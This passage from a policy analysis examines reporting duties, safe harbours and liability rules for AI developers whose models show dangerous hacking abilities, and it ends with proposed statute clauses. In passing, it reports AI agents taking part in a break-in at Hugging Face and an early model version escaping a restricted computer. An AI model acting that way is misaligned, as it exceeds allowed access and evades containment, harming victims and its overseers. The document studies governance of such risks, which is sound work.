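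CIRCIA would not cover either kind of finding, because a dangerous capability is not a cyber incident. It also places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an incident. If the rule had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, the company might have had to report the break-in, but OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' part in it.

### What the developer could send to CISA

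In the common test, neither law would require the developer to tell the government about its model before release. The 2015 Act would let it do so and would clearly protect the details of individual flaws, but it is unclear whether the Act would also protect the developer's conclusions about the model.

A cautious developer might therefore report only the flaws. Officials could patch a hundred pieces of software without learning that one unreleased model had found all the flaws and could soon find more. They might guess this from the number of reports, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention could leave the reporting to the software's maintainers.

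The developer could instead put its conclusions in the same email as the flaws, reasoning that they help describe the threat. If that reasoning was correct, the email would be exempt from public-records requests, and regulators could not use it against a lawful test. If not, the developer would have given an unprotected account of how dangerous it believed its model to be. Even if the email was protected, the hospital in the earlier example might show it to a jury.

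A developer that already wants to warn the government may accept those risks. The Act gives a reluctant developer little reason to write the email, since staying silent is lawful and creates no new document for the hospital's lawyers to find.

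## Safe harbours and conditional immunity proposed for AI developers

Congress wrote the 2015 cybersecurity Act long before companies had to decide whether to report AI models that could hack. Since 2024, researchers and a US senator have proposed protections specifically for AI companies. Most of the researchers want to protect companies that report what their models can do. The senator's bill would protect companies from some lawsuits over their models' mistakes if they publish enough about those models.

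### Reports to government, competitors and outside experts

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents and near misses. Its cybersecurity examples include evidence that a model can find software flaws and turn them into exploits. The Mythos Preview finding would clearly qualify, even though it came from a contained test.

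Governments would receive the most information, including how a company trained its model. Other developers and selected independent experts would learn only about risks, harms and safeguards. An incident report, for example, would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture and training data. To prevent free-riding, a developer would have to contribute reports to receive other companies' reports. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to tell one another about "capabilities of concern", but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the agreement's use as unclear.

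Kolt and colleagues outline a voluntary version and a compulsory one. In the voluntary version, developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. The deposit might keep routine reports coming, but a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model would probably give it up.

In the compulsory version, legislation would penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting and protect developers from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a narrow reading, this protection would stop a software maker from suing a developer for telling officials about a flaw. A broader reading might also stop a hospital from suing over an attack by a model that the developer had reported. The narrow reading seems more natural because the hospital's claim arises from the model's release, not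 the report. But a legislature shouldn't leave the choice to the courts, because the broad reading could prevent injured people from recovering compensation from the developer.

The proposal also leaves open when a report is due. A deadline set some days before release would pass the common test, but it would miss models the developer never releases. A deadline counted from the day a model crosses a capability threshold would cover both released and unreleased models, if somebody can define the threshold.

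### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately before they publish. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapt this practice to AI abilities that people could use for good or harm. Anyone who found such an ability, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester, would report it to a single government office. The office would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

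One of their hypothetical cases, published in June 2024, closely resembles what happened with Mythos Preview. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the office, which alerts CISA. CISA checks the result and escalates it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

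Anthropic briefed CISA in 2026, but the agency still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement. A clearinghouse might therefore have been more useful for making sure the right agency could act on the report than for obtaining it. It would also be cheap, since O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

O'Brien and colleagues prefer compulsory reporting, with penalties for silence and inaccuracy. In return, they want the office to protect companies from regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets and damage to their reputations. They work out the protection for trade secrets in most detail. The office would not ask how a company had achieved a capability, and trade secrets in a report would be exempt from public-records requests. On liability, they mainly point to the 2015 cybersecurity Act as a model,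 which leaves a company liable for the underlying danger.

If Congress passed no law, agencies could still promise developers by contract to use reports only in specified ways, as far as existing law allowed. Such a contract might reassure a developer about how CISA would use a report, but it would not bind an injured patient or a state attorney general.

The choice of office matters more now than it did in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues list several candidates, including the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls and the body now called CAISI, which they suggest might worry companies less because it is not a regulator. After the export order of June 2026, a developer's lawyer would surely prefer CAISI. But CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, so the lawyer would still want a legal barrier between it and the bureau.

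Many experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much because they fear a penalty for not reporting, or too little because they fear a report will fall outside the safe harbour. A legislature could remove the second fear by protecting any report that a company reasonably believed it had to make, even if the capability turned out to be below the reporting threshold.

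### A pilot for incident reports

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief on the weaknesses that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events, and checks that developers have fixed what went wrong. Finally, it recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

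A pilot is a sensible way to begin, because nobody knows how much protection AI companies need before they will report dangerous capabilities. Observers formed impressions of what happened to information sharing during the lapses of the 2015 Act, but nobody measured it well. A state could offer a safe harbour for three years and compare how quickly and fully developers reported before and during the trial. With only a handful of developers, though, one unusually open or secretive company could determine the result.

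GovAI's additions would have made the July break-in reportable, and they would also cover the escape of an early version of Mythos Preview from a restricted computer. They would not cover the model's hacking ability, so a safe harbour for incident reports alone would not protect the developer in the common test.

### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that offers far stronger protection, but for product errors. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make developers immune from civil lawsuits over certain errors by their products when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them in work for a client.

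To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, test methods, performance, limits and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape how the product behaves. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product can fail. The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

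*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, quotes her as saying the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals remain responsible for their advice. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor's insurance may pay much less than the patient could have recovered from the developer.

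The bill's rule on losing immunity is its most useful idea for capability reports. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after discovering a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm caused by the missing update. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its product often overlooks one kind of tumour. It has until 31 March to update the documents. If it does nothing and a doctor misses a tumour on 10 April because the documents lacked the warning, the patient can sue the developer. If the doctor misses the tumour on 20 March, the developer probably keeps its immunity unless it was reckless, even though it already knew of the fault. Thirty days would be far too long to protect a developer that hasn't disclosed that its model can break into hospital computer systems.

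The RISE Act would have no effect in the common test. It does not require developers to report to the government, and its immunity covers only errors a model makes when a professional uses it to serve a client. Mythos Preview made no error when it wrote working exploits, and a criminal who used it to shut down a hospital would not be such a professional, so the hospital could still sue the developer.

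VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted that companies would ask for wider redactions and public-interest groups for shorter deadlines. The bill may never get that far. AIP's legislative tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill's intended start date, 1 December 2025, has passed.

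### Protection for outside testers

Some proposed AI safe harbours would protect people from the company whose models they test. A researcher who tries to get a released model to do something dangerous usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) mentions an artist whose research found that the image generator Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account.

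Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers and to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. In return, testers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A company's promise cannot stop a criminal prosecution, although the Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI testers that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes the framework as voluntary.

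A developer can grant testers a safe harbour by itself, because it is the party that would sue them. A developer that reports its own finding may face action from officials, investors and injured people, and only a legislature can restrain all of them. The testers' safe harbour covers only models that the public can already use, so it would not have applied to Mythos Preview. Under the usual rules, a tester reports to the company, which then decides whether to tell the government.

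Even so, a law for developers could borrow one principle from Longpre and colleagues. They consider it essential that a company not have the sole right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, a right Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Likewise, a developer seeking protection for its own report should not judge its own good faith.

### The case against immunity

If Congress gives a company immunity, somebody else pays for the harm. In the earlier example, the developer warned officials in March and released its model anyway. If that warning made the developer immune, a patient injured in the later attack on a hospital could not recover damages from it, even though it had known of the danger and earned money from the release. She could sue the attacker if he were identified, but he would be unlikely to have the money to compensate her.

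Immunity might also change why companies report. A developer planning a risky release could file a report the day before just to gain immunity in case the release caused harm. Southwest Airlines' disclosure of its missed inspections shows how this can go wrong. An AI company's lawyers might also report every result that could conceivably lead to a lawsuit, and officials would have to find the important warnings among them.

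A further argument is that liability has to remain as a backstop because the other rules are weak. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues this in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, based on a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, so the government would probably discover an ability like Mythos Preview's for itself. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

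Khan calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of such a system and liability the "consequence layer", and argues that detection does not bind a company unless it has consequences. If Congress gave immunity to every developer that reported, a company could describe a danger to officials, ignore their advice and not be liable for any harm that followed. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" in its own text, so at least one leading developer is not publicly asking for full immunity.

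Khan also acknowledges the limits of liability. A court judgment does not undo a catastrophe, which is a good reason to want early reports as well. She notes that Congress would have to decide what standard of care applies, who may sue, and whether compliance with the framework is a safe harbour or only evidence of due care. Treating compliance as evidence seems better for reporting, because a jury could hear that a developer had reported promptly and taken officials' advice, and still find it careless.

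### Narrower protections

A use limit, like those in CIRCIA and H.R. 9477, answers much of this criticism because the patient could still sue and prove her case from other evidence. She might be unable to use the clearest account of the danger, but she loses nothing if the company would never have written it without the promise of protection.

The law could withdraw protection from a developer that delays, but a strict deadline would give a company that missed it by a day a new reason never to report. An AI law could instead accept late reports, as the aviation programme for employees does, but fine the developer for the delay. A late reporter would then lose its protection only if officials already knew what it was reporting.

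Continued release is a stronger reason for forfeiture. If the March report said that the company would block hospital attacks before release, and the company then released the model without doing so, it would lose the use limit, and the patient's lawyers could read the report to the jury. A company that added the safeguards it had described would keep the protection even if a criminal eventually got past them. A report would therefore do little to protect a developer that released a model recklessly, and the developer controls whether it meets the condition.

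Finally, the statute could include one sentence stating that a report never protects the developer from liability for later harm, because Kolt and colleagues' wording leaves some doubt about this.

The price of these limits is a weaker incentive to report, so the law would need a reporting duty as well.

### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

A developer that must report dangerous findings can avoid having any to report by not testing for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell set out the economics of this problem for ordinary products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

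In their model, a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers will pay less for a product they think is dangerous. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers grow suspicious of silent firms, but they cannot tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested.

In an invented example of the effect, 100 firms each sell a different product. Half the products are harmless, and the other half do an average of $8 of harm to each buyer. A firm earns $100,000 if buyers know its product is harmless, $36,000 if they expect the overall average of $4 of harm, and $4,000 if they know the harm is $8.

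If firms must disclose what they find, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning $100,000 or $4,000, for an average of $52,000. A firm that does not test earns $36,000, so the test is worth $16,000.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and 40 firms test. Twenty get bad results and stay silent, along with the 60 that never tested. The average harm from these 80 products is $5, and when that much harm is expected, each silent firm earns $25,000. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning $100,000 or $25,000. The average is $62,500, which is $37,500 more than it would earn without testing, so the test is now worth $37,500. A firm whose test would cost $20,000 would run it only if it could hide a bad result.

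In the general model, π(h) is a firm's profit when buyers expect harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), which is the firm's average profit if buyers learn the true harm minus its profit if they expect the average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, it is worth the integral of [π(h) − π(s)]f(h) from h = 0 to s, where s is the harm buyers expect from a firm that discloses nothing and f(h) is the probability density of h. Polinsky and Shavell prove that a test is always worth more under voluntary disclosure.

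They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so more of them discover and publish good news. That advantage matters less for dangerous AI models, because a government mainly needs the bad news. A test whose results stay secret can still do some good if the developer responds by strengthening its safeguards.

The effect on testing disappears in their basic model under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation do not care how dangerous the product is, so disclosing a bad result does not reduce sales, and the firm has the same reason to test whether or not it must disclose. The effect remains under negligence, because firms in the model take the care that courts require and so never owe compensation.

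The strict-liability result would apply only partly to AI developers. A small developer could not pay the damages from a billion-dollar attack, so victims could not count on compensation. Many victims would be hospital patients rather than the developer's customers. The model behind the result also leaves out governments, which might delay a release or restrict exports after reading a report. But strict liability would make a report less damaging to the developer in court, since an injured person would not need to prove what the developer had known.

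Strict liability could also give developers a reason to warn people. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when buyers can take precautions, a strictly liable firm may want to disclose even bad results, because careful buyers suffer less harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that had to pay for the damage from attacks on hospitals would save money by helping the hospitals patch their software first.

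Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could regulate testing perfectly, since firms could no longer avoid bad news by not testing. Real testing rules have gaps. For example, US law requires bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. An AI agency would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a developer could run the required hacking test without trying very hard to make the model succeed.

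### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for hacking ability. Without testing, its expected liability is $2 million, which is the chance of a successful lawsuit multiplied by the lawsuit's cost. Testing costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing a finding that the company must report. Assume that testing and reporting remove the original $2 million risk.

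If a company tests its model for $1 million, there is a 10% chance that the test will lead to a report. A report would cost $5 million in delay and $20 million in litigation, so the expected cost of testing is $3.5 million ($1 million plus 10% of $25 million). Not testing has an expected cost of $2 million, so the company saves $1.5 million by not testing. If the law protected it from the litigation, the expected cost of testing would fall to $1.5 million ($1 million plus 10% of $5 million), and the company would test.

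| | Delay costs $5 million | Delay costs $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Test and report, no protection | $3.5 million | $11 million |
| Test and report, protected from litigation | $1.5 million | $9 million |

If the delay costs $80 million, protection from lawsuits does not change the decision. Only a duty to test would change it, unless the government could shorten the delay. Even with the protection, the expected penalty for breaking that duty would have to exceed $7 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be much too low.

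In this example, testing is worthwhile only if a report costs less than $10 million in total. With a $5 million delay, the law would have to remove more than $15 million of the $20 million in litigation costs. A use limit might not achieve that, because claimants could still obtain the original test results. If it removed only half the litigation cost, testing would cost $2.5 million and the company still would not test. The narrow protection that is fairest to victims may therefore be too weak by itself to encourage testing, which is another reason to require tests.

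### Clauses for a workable statute

A statute that took these problems seriously would need clauses along the following lines. The periods are suggestions.

- A developer of a highly capable model must test it for help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction, before release and before wide internal use. An agency sets minimum standards for the effort testers make, and the penalty exceeds what a developer could save by not testing.
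- The developer must report when its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a model, released or not, has crossed a published capability threshold. Nobody need have suffered harm or broken a law. The developer knows what any employee able to understand the result knows, and the agency updates the thresholds as models improve.
- The developer sends a short notice within seven days and the details within 30. It may not release the model until ten days after the notice, unless the recipient agrees, so that officials have time to warn those at risk.
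- The recipient has no power over exports or releases. It passes urgent reports to the agency best able to act, such as CISA, within 24 hours.
- Nobody may use the report, or drafts made only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer. This binds federal and state authorities as well as private claimants, and it covers a report that the developer reasonably but wrongly thought it had to make. Original test results, emails and logs remain available to claimants.
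- If the developer cites its report in its own defence, the other side may use the report too. A company should not be able to tell a jury that it warned the government while hiding what the warning said.
- The report gives no immunity for releasing the model, for weak safeguards or for later harm.
- The developer loses the use limit if it knowingly misleads the recipient, reports late after officials have already learned of the finding, or offers the model without the safeguards it described. A court decides whether it has done so.
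- Officials may act on a report to prevent harm. Except in an emergency, they must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before they restrict the model.
- The agency may waive the penalty for an honest mistake about the deadline, but not for deliberate silence. Its technical staff check that the developer has made the fixes it promised.
- Employees, contractors and outside testers may report to the same recipient without retaliation or a lawsuit from the developer. If a company decides not to report, one of them may be the government's only source.
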